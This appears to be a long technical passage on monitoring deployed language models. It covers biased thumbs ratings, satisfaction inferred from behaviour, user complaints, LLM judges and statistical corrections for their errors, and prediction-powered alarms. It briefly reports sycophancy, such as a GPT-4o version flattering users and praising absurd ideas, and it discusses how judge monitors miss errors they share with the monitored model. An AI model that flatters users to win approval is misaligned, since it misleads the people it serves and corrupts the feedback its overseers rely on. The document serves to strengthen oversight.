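Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are unsatisfactory. Dissatisfied users rate 5% of the answers they receive, and satisfied users rate 1%. Out of 10,000 answers:

- 1,000 are unsatisfactory, and 5% of these get a thumbs-down, which makes 50.
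- 9,000 are satisfactory, and 1% of these get a thumbs-up, which makes 90.

The share of thumbs-down is 50/140, or 36%, more than three times the true rate of dissatisfaction. Changes in the share can also mislead an operator, because the size of the exaggeration is not fixed. If the company makes the buttons more prominent and satisfied users start to rate 2% of answers, there will be 180 thumbs-up, and the share of thumbs-down will fall to 50/230, or 22%, even though quality has not changed.

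The general relationship is simplest in odds, meaning the number of bad cases for each good one:

odds of a thumbs-down among ratings = odds of an unsatisfactory answer × (rating rate of dissatisfied users / rating rate of satisfied users).

In the example, 1/9 × 5 gives 50/90. The operator sees only the left-hand side of the equation, so a fall from 36% to 22% could equally mean that the share of unsatisfactory answers had dropped from 10% to about 5.3% while everyone's habits stayed the same.

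It helps to count thumbs-down per answer instead of per rating. That figure stays at 50 per 10,000 answers if satisfied users only rate more often, but drops to about 26 if quality improves. It will still be misleading if dissatisfied users change their rating habits, for example because they have stopped using the buttons. To distinguish such a change from a change in quality, the operator has to find out what people who gave no rating thought of their answers.

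*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) applies the reweighting described earlier to ratings, weighting each topic's approval rate by the topic's share of all traffic instead of its share of the ratings. This corrects for differences in how often groups rate, such as programmers rating more often than people who want recipes. The method assumes that within a topic, users' decision to rate is unrelated to their satisfaction. If all 10,000 answers in the example were about the same topic, reweighting would leave the estimate at 36%.

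An A/B test solves part of the problem. If the company assigns users at random, both groups start with the same rating habits, but the new version can then change those habits. Suppose 36% of the old version's ratings are thumbs-down. If flattery makes satisfied users of the new version twice as likely to press thumbs-up, its thumbs-down share will be 22%, even if the same share of users is dissatisfied with each version.

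Users' rating habits can also drift over months. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in Claude's ratings data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. One explanation they consider is that as models improve, fewer people submit ratings to report simple failures, so potentially harmful conversations make up a larger share of the data. They could not distinguish this effect from a real increase in potentially harmful conversations.

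### Satisfaction inferred from behaviour

Because ratings are scarce, researchers have looked for signs of satisfaction in users' ordinary behavior. Search companies have long used clicks this way. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) applies the idea to AI-written summaries above search results, using how long people look at the summary, which documents they open and how they reword the query. In a chat, the obvious signal is the user's next message.

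*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. A language model classified the sentiment of each prompt that followed an answer. Early attempts misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so a second step separated the developer's own words from the error log. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) instead searched public conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, for messages in which people praised an answer, rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake or asked for missing information. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) addressed the harder task of telling from a ChatGPT user's next message whether that user had privately marked the answer as dissatisfying.

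| | How often the signal occurs | Accuracy | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues: sentiment | About 8% of turns (thumbs ratings: 0.6%) | 75% match | Labels by two of the researchers |
| Liu and colleagues: praise, rephrasing, correction | Over half of users' later messages | 61% precision, 36% recall | Labels by the researchers |
| Saito and colleagues: dissatisfaction | 17.8% of messages | Average precision up to 33% | Users' own labels |
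| Han and colleagues: Love reactions | 0.1% of chatbot messages | 0.95 correlation across ten model versions | Actual rate of Love reactions |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant messages that the detector flagged. For Saito and colleagues, the table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

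The 33% is therefore about 15 points better than guessing, and on average roughly two out of three alarms would be false. The user's message may contribute little to this gain, because the same small model scored 32% when it saw only the chatbot's answer. GPT-5.1, a far larger model that had no training on the task, reached 26% at best. Some dissatisfied users' messages give almost no sign of it. One person, who had asked for ten more uses for a brick, marked the previous answer as dissatisfying but wrote only "5 more". The dataset has only 107 English conversations, and scores varied by several points depending on how Saito and colleagues divided it, so small differences between methods mean little.

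The accuracy figures in the table look better when outside readers supply the labels, because these readers can only judge what a message expresses. Two readers of the developers' prompts agreed well, with a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But outside readers do not always agree even on what a message expresses. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of a large analysis of ChatGPT messages, points out that the human annotators in that analysis had a kappa of just 0.13 on the quality of an interaction.

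Signs of user approval are also only weakly linked to later behaviour. Developers whose prompts sounded more positive were slightly more likely to be using the tool in the following weeks (correlation 0.15). At Meta, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of a new user's messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The correlation of 0.95 in the last row of the table shows only that Love reactions can be predicted, not that they measure quality.

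Inferred signals would help little with a model like HH, because a flattered user has no reason to rephrase the question or sound annoyed. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these prompts, they saw that people often praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Other behaviour is ambiguous. *TRACE* (2026), a system for improving AI agents, treats an abrupt end to a session as strong evidence of dissatisfaction, while OpenAI writes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

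### Complaints as leads

The A/B test missed the fault in GPT-4o, but users' complaints made it obvious within two days of the full release. The complaints could do this because they contained the question, the answer and an explanation of what was wrong, all of which a thumbs-down lacks.

The people who complained were a poor sample of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and they chose their most absurd examples, such as ChatGPT's view that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. This bias would distort an estimate of how often the model flattered people, but it matters much less when the aim is to discover that a fault exists. Screenshots alone are not enough to confirm a fault, since they may leave out earlier instructions that asked for the behaviour. An engineer can instead put the same question to the old and new versions several times each. If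 the new version reliably praises the cafe and the old one does not, the complaint is confirmed, regardless of who sent it. Engineers can then use a random sample of conversations to estimate how common the problem is.

Complaints are especially useful for finding rare faults. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000 and all of those users give a thumbs-down, average approval moves by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is easily lost in ordinary variation. One user who describes the advice in detail gives the operator something to look for. Anthropic also had user complaints as evidence when its Claude service developed faults later in 2025.

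Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much information such corrections contain. They took 1,000 real cases in which a user had objected to an answer and discarded those where the objection reflected only personal taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. For the remaining cases, a little under half, they asked a model to improve the answer either with or without seeing the objection. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. Another model judged whether each issue had been resolved, and its judgments on these real cases agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24). The evidence is firmer for answers into which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors, where the kappa was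 0.81. For those answers, feedback raised the success rate from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% for Qwen3-8B.

This suggests that the weak detectors of the previous section are better used as filters. A detector that is wrong two times out of three is useless as a quality score, but it can still save time if someone reads what it flags. Nam and colleagues propose their sentiment analysis mainly for this purpose. In *TRACE*, a session goes to a component that looks for the cause of the problem when the user gives a thumbs-down, a tool fails, or the system detects frustration with enough confidence.

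Positive feedback can also be a reason to investigate a model. In March 2025, a month before the release of HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. An approval score would have counted each of these in the model's favour. Altman forwarded them to colleagues to look into, but the company was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it did not see how widespread the problem was. It has since developed a way to forecast such behaviour in a new model before release by replaying past conversations with it.

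Not every user complaint identifies a fault. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which outside experts found safer for people in distress. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. By October, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and had linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

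## Using a language model as judge: its errors and how to correct for them

User ratings cover few answers and favour flattering ones. An operator can have a second language model, called an LLM judge, grade every answer or a random sample. This is far cheaper than using human graders. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three fast commercial models each make the same 5,003 judgements, at a cost of roughly $2 to $20 per model.

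Even if a judge's mistakes are random, they do not cancel out over many answers. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of them all. Out of 100 answers, it fails 9 of the 90 good ones and passes 1 of the 10 bad ones, so 82% pass instead of 90%. An operator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the pass rate, if those error rates have not changed since they were measured.

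### From free text to a verdict

The judge's prompt contains the user's request, the output to grade and a rubric that lists the criteria. For a shop's customer service assistant, one criterion might be that the answer gives the right deadline for returning goods. Sometimes the prompt also contains a reference answer, which is a correct answer prepared in advance. The judge usually writes a short explanation and then one of the permitted verdicts, such as "met" or "unmet", which a program extracts. A rule then combines the verdicts, for example by passing an answer only if it meets all the criteria.

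Small choices in this procedure can affect the verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch mostly sent the judge one criterion at a time, because a favourable verdict on one criterion can influence the verdicts on others. They also shuffled the order of the permitted verdicts, since judges can favour a position in a list. Even so, when they ran one judge twice on 82 items, it gave the same verdict on only 71.

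Judges also tend to err in one direction. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that they are better at recognising correct answers than incorrect ones. Operators need the opposite, because the purpose of a monitor is to find bad answers.

### What human grades establish

To measure the judge's errors, the operator has people grade a few hundred outputs that the judge has also graded. This calibration set gives the judge's sensitivity, q₁, which is the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity, q₀, which is the share of bad outputs it fails.

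Calculating either rate means treating the human grade as correct, but people often disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch compared individual raters' grades with the rounded average of the other raters' grades in six collections of essays, dialogues and answers. Depending on the collection, a rater matched that average 51% to 73% of the time. The raters mostly used scales with several levels, so some of these mismatches are small. In the essay collection, 47% of the average grades fell exactly halfway between two levels, so the grade counted as correct depended on the rounding rule.

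If human raters follow a written protocol and mostly agree, comparing the judge's grades with theirs shows how often the judge reaches the verdict that the protocol would produce. That verdict may still be wrong, particularly if the raters could not check the facts. A judge can also match human grades without assessing the intended quality. In one collection of long answers, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the human grade 68% of the time, and no judge did significantly better.

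When raters are evenly split, no single verdict is correct, so the operator could instead estimate what share of people would accept the answer. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to predict such a distribution of opinions, but notes that most existing datasets have only one human grade per item, which hides any disagreement. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that judges trained on human grades inherit the graders' biases and inconsistencies.

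### From the pass rate to the true quality

Let θ be the true share of good outputs. The judge passes a share q₁ of these and, by mistake, a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones. The expected pass rate is therefore

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Collecting the terms with θ gives p = θ(q₁ + q₀ − 1) + (1 − q₀), so

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad outputs equally often, in which case the pass rate contains no information about quality.

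Suppose the customer service assistant's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. At launch, 90% of the answers are good, and the judge passes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%. If the share of good answers falls to 70%, the judge passes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%. The raw pass rate falls by only 12 points when quality falls by 20, because a change in the pass rate is J times the change in quality. The correction recovers both values, since (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6 = 90% and (0.72 − 0.3)/0.6 = 70%.

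The correction estimates the share of answers that the human graders would pass, so it inherits their errors. Suppose they wrongly mark 5% of the good launch answers as bad, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Out of 1,000 answers, they mark 145 as bad: the 100 bad ones and 45 good ones. The judge fails 70 of the bad ones and about 4.5 of those 45 good ones, so its measured specificity is only 0.51, although its real specificity is 0.7. The corrected quality is then 85.5%, the share that the human graders would have passed, while the true quality is 90%.

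### How precise the corrected figure is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to LLM judges and add a confidence interval that reflects the limited size of both samples. With n judged outputs and a calibration set of m₁ good and m₀ bad outputs, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

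A judge with a J of 0.3 therefore has a standard error at least twice as large as one with a J of 0.6, other things being equal.

In simulations with the example's error rates, 1,000 judged outputs and a calibration set of 200, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true quality about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except when the true quality was near 75%, where this judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. Lee and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They estimated how often each of six models won, using 10% of the comparisons for calibration. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

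At a true quality of 70%, the example judge's estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points either way with 1,000 judged outputs and 100 calibration outputs of each kind. Estimating quality directly from 200 human grades would have given a margin of about 6 points. Lee and colleagues show that using a judge is better than human grading alone only if the judge is accurate enough. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even with unlimited judged outputs. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

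The judge becomes more useful when the operator can reuse the same calibration set. Suppose the operator runs the judge on 10,000 outputs at launch and another 10,000 later, after quality has fallen from 90% to 85%. The pass rate drops from 84% to 81%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives the 5-point fall in quality, which is about five standard errors, including the uncertainty from the 200 calibration outputs. Detecting the fall as clearly with human grades alone would take thousands of new grades. However, reusing the calibration set this way depends on the judge having the same error rates in both periods.

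### Which shifts the correction survives

Lee and colleagues prove that the correction stays unbiased when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. This resembles label shift, where there are more bad answers than before but the judge detects the same share of them. Some other corrections fail in this situation, such as adding the average gap between human and judge grades in the calibration set to the judge's new pass rate. In the example, the gap at launch was 90% − 84% = 6 points, so the estimate after the fall would be 72% + 6 points = 78% instead of 70%. Prediction-powered inference uses this kind of estimate, which works when the human grades come from the same period as the outputs.

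The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when the judge's error rates change. For example, specificity could fall to 0.4 if the new traffic contains questions whose bad answers the judge rarely catches.

| | True quality | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pass rate | Corrected with launch rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 90% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 84% | 90% |
| Only quality falls | 70% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 72% | 70% |
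| Quality and specificity fall | 70% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 81% | 85% |
| Only sensitivity falls | 90% | 0.867 | 0.7 | 81% | 85% |

In the last two rows, the operator sees the same pass rate and computes the same corrected quality, although the true quality differs by 20 points.

The judge's overall error rates can change even if its error rates on each type of question stay the same. Suppose its specificity is 0.75 on familiar questions and 0.25 on questions about a new product. At launch, 90% of the bad answers concern familiar questions, so its overall specificity is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. If the new product later accounts for 70% of the bad answers, overall specificity falls to 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4. The operator can correct for this by measuring the error rates separately for each type, which requires enough human grades for each. Lee and colleagues suggest doing the same for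 short and long answers, since length can influence a judge.

The judge may also change. Rao and Callison-Burch accessed most of their judges through model names that did not specify a fixed version, so the provider could replace the model without changing the name. Rerunning the judge on the old calibration set can reveal such a change, but it cannot show whether the monitored model has begun to make different mistakes.

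An operator who is unsure of the judge's error rates can report a range. If specificity could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7 and sensitivity is still 0.9, a pass rate of 81% means that between 70% and 85% of outputs are good. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops an estimator from such limits on the judge's error rates, including a version for judges that are more reliable on some outputs than on others.

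### Reusing a calibration set for another model

Operators regularly replace the model they monitor and would rather not grade a new calibration set each time. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a judge's error rates on one model's answers are used to correct the results for another. The two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A third of the questions were used for calibration, and the error rates were measured only on Qwen's answers to them.

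These are the results for biology with the judge Mistral Large:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Specificity | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

Gemma was really 5 points better, but the raw pass rates put it 13 points behind, and the correction widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge had rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers. Qwen's error rates implied that the judge would reject only about 1% of them, so the correction counted nearly all of these rejections as Gemma's mistakes and then divided by Qwen's J of 0.38. With another judge, Gemma 4 31B, the corrected difference was also in the wrong direction, at 22 points.

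Using each model's own error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, because the judge's J for Gemma was only 0.09. A method that relied mainly on human grades of each model's own answers got the direction right but put Gemma 15 points ahead. In mathematics, the models were practically equal and the judges' J values for the two did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between models, but as warning signs, since good values do not guarantee a good estimate.

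The models were small, and judging reasoning with the final answer removed is harder than most monitoring, but the mechanism applies more widely. For a given mismatch in error rates, the bias is inversely proportional to J, so reuse is riskiest with a weak judge.

### Identical prompts, different style

Watching users' prompts for changes will not protect the operator from this problem. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) points out that a new model can answer the same prompts in a different style, which the judge may be biased towards. A judge that favours long answers, for example, will give a wordier model higher scores even if its answers are no better.

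One method combines a cheap judge's scores with a small number of grades from a more expensive source, called the oracle. A curve fitted to the original model's answers converts the judge's scores into estimated oracle grades. For each new model, the operator obtains oracle grades for 50 to 200 answers and checks whether the average difference between the actual and estimated grades is zero. If it clearly is not, the operator either fits a new curve or does not report a quality level for that model.

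Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the oracle. They fitted the curve to answers from Llama 3.3 70B. It still held for a second run of that model, for the same model with a different system prompt, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a version told to be unhelpful, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

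The three passes suggest that a calibration can survive an ordinary update, in contrast to Fiedler's results. But all the models belonged to the Llama family, and both the judge and the oracle came from OpenAI, so they may share preferences that human graders lack. The failure was also easy to detect. If the differences for individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit of 100 answers has a standard error of 0.02, so it would catch a gap of 0.31 but usually miss one of 0.02. And because the test checks only the average, a model can pass even if the curve underestimates its good answers and overestimates its bad ones.

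A separate experiment tested the curve against the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 pairs of answers that people had compared. When the calibration and test sets had the same proportion of wins, the curve was much more precise, partly because it used the judge's full score and not only a pass or fail. Landesberg and Narayan then changed the proportion of wins in the calibration set to 30% or 70% and left it at about 51% in the test set. The curve's estimates were off by 14 points in one direction or the other, but the average bias of the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed below 0.7 points. An operator who expects quality to change therefore has a strong reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen, provided that the judge's error rates are stable.

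### Moving to a new subject

Some judges report a probability that an answer is correct, which operators may use to decide which answers a person should review. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a formula that makes these probabilities accurate in one subject also works in another. They tested 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model, old subject and new subject, using 13 judges, two small answering models and eight subjects such as mathematics, summarising and programming.

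A large difference between the answering model's accuracy in the two subjects was a poor warning sign that the old formula would do harm. The correlation between the difference and the harm was 0.25 for one answering model and 0.09 for the other, and neither was clearly different from zero. Reweighting the old data to resemble the new subject did not help, because texts from different subjects had almost nothing in common.

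Fitting the formula to 16 graded answers from the new subject worked better. Afrin and Shihab counted how often each approach made the probabilities less accurate. Platt scaling, a formula with two adjustable numbers, did so in 34% of cases with old labels and 12% with new ones. Temperature scaling, which has only one adjustable number, did so in 13% and 9%. Temperature scaling therefore avoided most of the harm even with old labels, and new labels made a large difference only to Platt scaling. The results for any single combination are noisy because each is based on 24 test answers.

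Afrin and Shihab also prove that without new labels or an assumption about the shift, no method can guarantee accurate probabilities, just as none can guarantee a correct estimate of a classifier's accuracy.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

The judge's specificity may be lowest where the monitored model fails, because language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, as did accurate models from different companies.

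Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict because some wrong options are more plausible than others. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share a mistake. But the reason for a shared mistake hardly matters for monitoring, because a judge that favors the same wrong option as the monitored model will pass the answer.

These figures could explain the drop in specificity in the customer service example. Suppose a judge has no reference answer and passes an output if it matches the answer the judge would have given. Suppose also that the judge would be wrong on half of the questions the assistant gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, their answers match 60% of the time. The judge then passes 30% of the bad answers, so its specificity is 0.7. If new traffic brings questions on which the judge is wrong every time the assistant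 is, it passes 60% of the bad answers, and specificity falls to 0.4.

Kim and colleagues simulated a language model judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge separately.

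Language model judges tend to favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without reference answers. After accounting for the models' accuracy, they found that the similarity between a judge's mistakes and a model's still correlated with the judge's marks at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable, so a more capable judge is not necessarily more independent of the models it marks.

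Adding more judges may not reduce errors much. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary LLM judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for fixed answers and write no explanation. They examined each decision model's most confident errors, as determined by human grades. The LLM judges repeated 96% of Jev's errors, when about 50% would be expected from independent judges with the same general leanings. They repeated 87% of the Decider's errors, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive LLM judges still repeated 95% of Jev's errors, and letting the judges reason for longer did not help. Combining several judges' verdicts was never reliably more accurate than using the best single judge.

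These percentages come from only 84 errors per decision model, and some may not be errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items graded by several people, 62 were on items where those people disagreed. The comparison does show that agreement among several judges is weak evidence that they are right, but because it only compares judges with each other, it doesn't show how often a judge repeats the mistakes of the model it monitors.

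### References, tools and narrow rubrics

Much of this evidence comes from judges that were not given a reference answer. A judge with a correct reference answer doesn't need to know the answer itself, so it need not share the monitored model's mistake. Reference answers therefore help with questions that have a known answer, but most live traffic arrives without one.

Judges also do not always follow the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked judges to grade by them. It found that judges could follow the reference substantially less when it conflicted with what they had learned in training, even in trivial cases. Resisting a false reference is partly a sign of knowledge, but the same conflict arises when the right answer has changed since the judge's training, which is when a reference is most valuable.

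The judge can also solve the problem itself before grading. *Do Before You Judge* finds that this makes judges much better at catching wrong answers when their own solution is right. When their solution is wrong, they still use it as a reference and reject correct answers. The technique therefore helps on problems the judge could already solve, but it does not remove mistakes that the judge shares with the monitored model.

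Tools can supply evidence that neither model has. The case for them is strongest in programming, where a judge that only reads the code may be almost useless. In one of Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, the average J for judging whether code was correct was 0.05, so a 20-point fall in quality would lower the pass rate by one point. Running the code against tests supplies much of the missing information. A search engine or a company's order database could help a judge check factual claims, but not whether personal advice was wise.

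Narrow rubrics replace a general impression with specific questions. On yes-or-no checks of whether chemistry answers contained particular points, the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study agreed with the human grade 76% to 81% of the time. LLM judges still shared errors on another set of yes-or-no checks, for health advice, where they repeated 44% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 25%. A narrow rubric makes it faster to collect new human grades, since a person can check a return deadline in seconds. But it covers only the criteria it lists, so the customer service judge will pass an answer that gives the right deadline and insults the customer, unless the rubric also has a criterion for politeness.

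## Raising an alarm from a few human labels: prediction-powered risk monitoring

An operator who doubts an old calibration set can have people continually grade small random samples of current traffic. A few hundred human grades give only a rough estimate of quality, but the operator can combine them with a judge's verdicts on thousands of other answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (February 2026) introduces PPRM, an alarm method based on this combination.

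### Two hundred human grades and ten thousand verdicts

The estimate comes from prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements, and they note that survey statisticians have long used a similar "difference estimator". Count each error as 1 and each good answer as 0. Then

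estimated error rate = average judge mark on N answers + average of (human mark − judge mark) on n answers graded by both.

Suppose the judge finds errors in 12% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the judge finds errors in 10% and people find errors in 16%. The judge's figure is 6 points too low on those 200 answers, so the estimate is 12% + 6% = 18%. This is higher than the 16% that people found because the judge found errors in a smaller share of the 200 answers than of the 10,000.

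The precision depends mainly on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 8% of the 200 answers, people found 14 errors that the judge missed, and the judge marked 2 good answers as errors. The difference between the two marks has a variance of 0.08 − 0.06² = 0.0764, and the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.0764/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/10,000) ≈ 2.0 points.

An estimate from the 200 human grades alone has a standard error of √(0.16 × 0.84/200) ≈ 2.6 points. Getting the same precision without the judge as with it would take about 340 human grades. Running the judge on a million more answers would barely help, since nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 human grades.

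A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge and the human labels disagreed on 16% of the answers, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the operator would do better to ignore the judge. The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's marks by a weight, where 0 means ignoring them. The best weight here is about 0.37, which lowers the standard error to 2.5 points. But the operator has to estimate the weight from the same few labels, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, a weakly correlated judge helps only above a minimum number of labels, and a judge whose marks are uncorrelated with the human ones always makes the estimate less precise.

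Even a good judge can reduce the number of labels needed only by a limited amount. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if the judge's grades are correct no more often than the monitored model's answers, no unbiased correction of this kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. An operator of a leading model will rarely have a much stronger judge.

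### Why the grades must be fresh and random

In the customer service example from the previous section, the judge passed 81% of answers both when quality had fallen to 70% and when it was still 90%, so the operator could not use the launch error rates to tell the two situations apart. The operator can tell them apart by having people grade a fresh sample of answers. If quality has fallen, people would pass about 70% of the sample, so the operator subtracts 11 points from the judge's pass rate. If quality is still 90%, people would pass about 90%, so the operator adds 9 points.

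The operator doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity, or why they changed. The new sample contains the same kinds of new questions and mistakes as the rest of the traffic, so the average gap between human and judge in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the gap across all traffic. For the same reason, the method needs no assumption about the kind of shift, unlike estimates made without labels. A deteriorating judge still makes the estimate less precise. With 200 new human grades in the first situation, the unweighted estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the human grades alone.

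This method requires the operator to draw the human-graded sample at random from the traffic that the judge also grades. Grading 200 complaints would show how far the judge is wrong about complaints, but not about traffic as a whole. The operator may sample some kinds of answer more often than others, provided it chooses the selection probabilities and weights each answer by the inverse of its probability. An answer with a 2% chance of selection counts as 50 answers, and one with a 20% chance counts as 5. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of answer where the judge predicts those ratings poorly.

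In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) adjust these probabilities as grades come in. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, they needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide, while the next best method needed about 1,100. The interval is valid no matter how biased the judges are, but the method assumes that the traffic and the right grades keep the same distribution throughout. It is therefore better suited to measuring quality over a stable period than to detecting a decline.

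Fresh human grades correct the estimate but don't show whether the judge has changed. Rerunning the judge on an old graded set can show this. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had the current judge repeatedly re-score 200 items whose human grades stayed fixed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as judge, most scores rose by a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. The test detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items of traffic.

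### Why daily checks cause false alarms

A 95% confidence interval computed once misses the true value 5% of the time. An operator who recomputes it every day on a dashboard and reacts the first time it looks bad is more likely to get a false alarm. If each day's test used only that day's data, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Tests on accumulating data share observations, so the probability grows more slowly, but ten evenly spaced checks still raise it from 5% to about 19%.

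The problem is well known from A/B tests. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) reports that checking continuously can more than double the false-alarm rate within 10,000 samples, and that an operator who never stops checking is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Li tried what he describes as the industry's standard practice, a test at the 5% level on a moving window, repeated at every new observation. When nothing had changed, it raised an alarm in 75% of the assistant-answer runs and 67% of the summary runs.

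Dividing the 5% among all the planned checks would keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. But successive checks share most of their data, and *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* shows that a correction that ignores this overlap makes real problems harder to detect.

An anytime-valid bound is designed for repeated checking. A series of 95% intervals is anytime-valid if there is at least a 95% probability that every interval in the series, however long it runs, contains the true value at that time. The operator can therefore check the interval after each answer and stop whenever the result seems clear.

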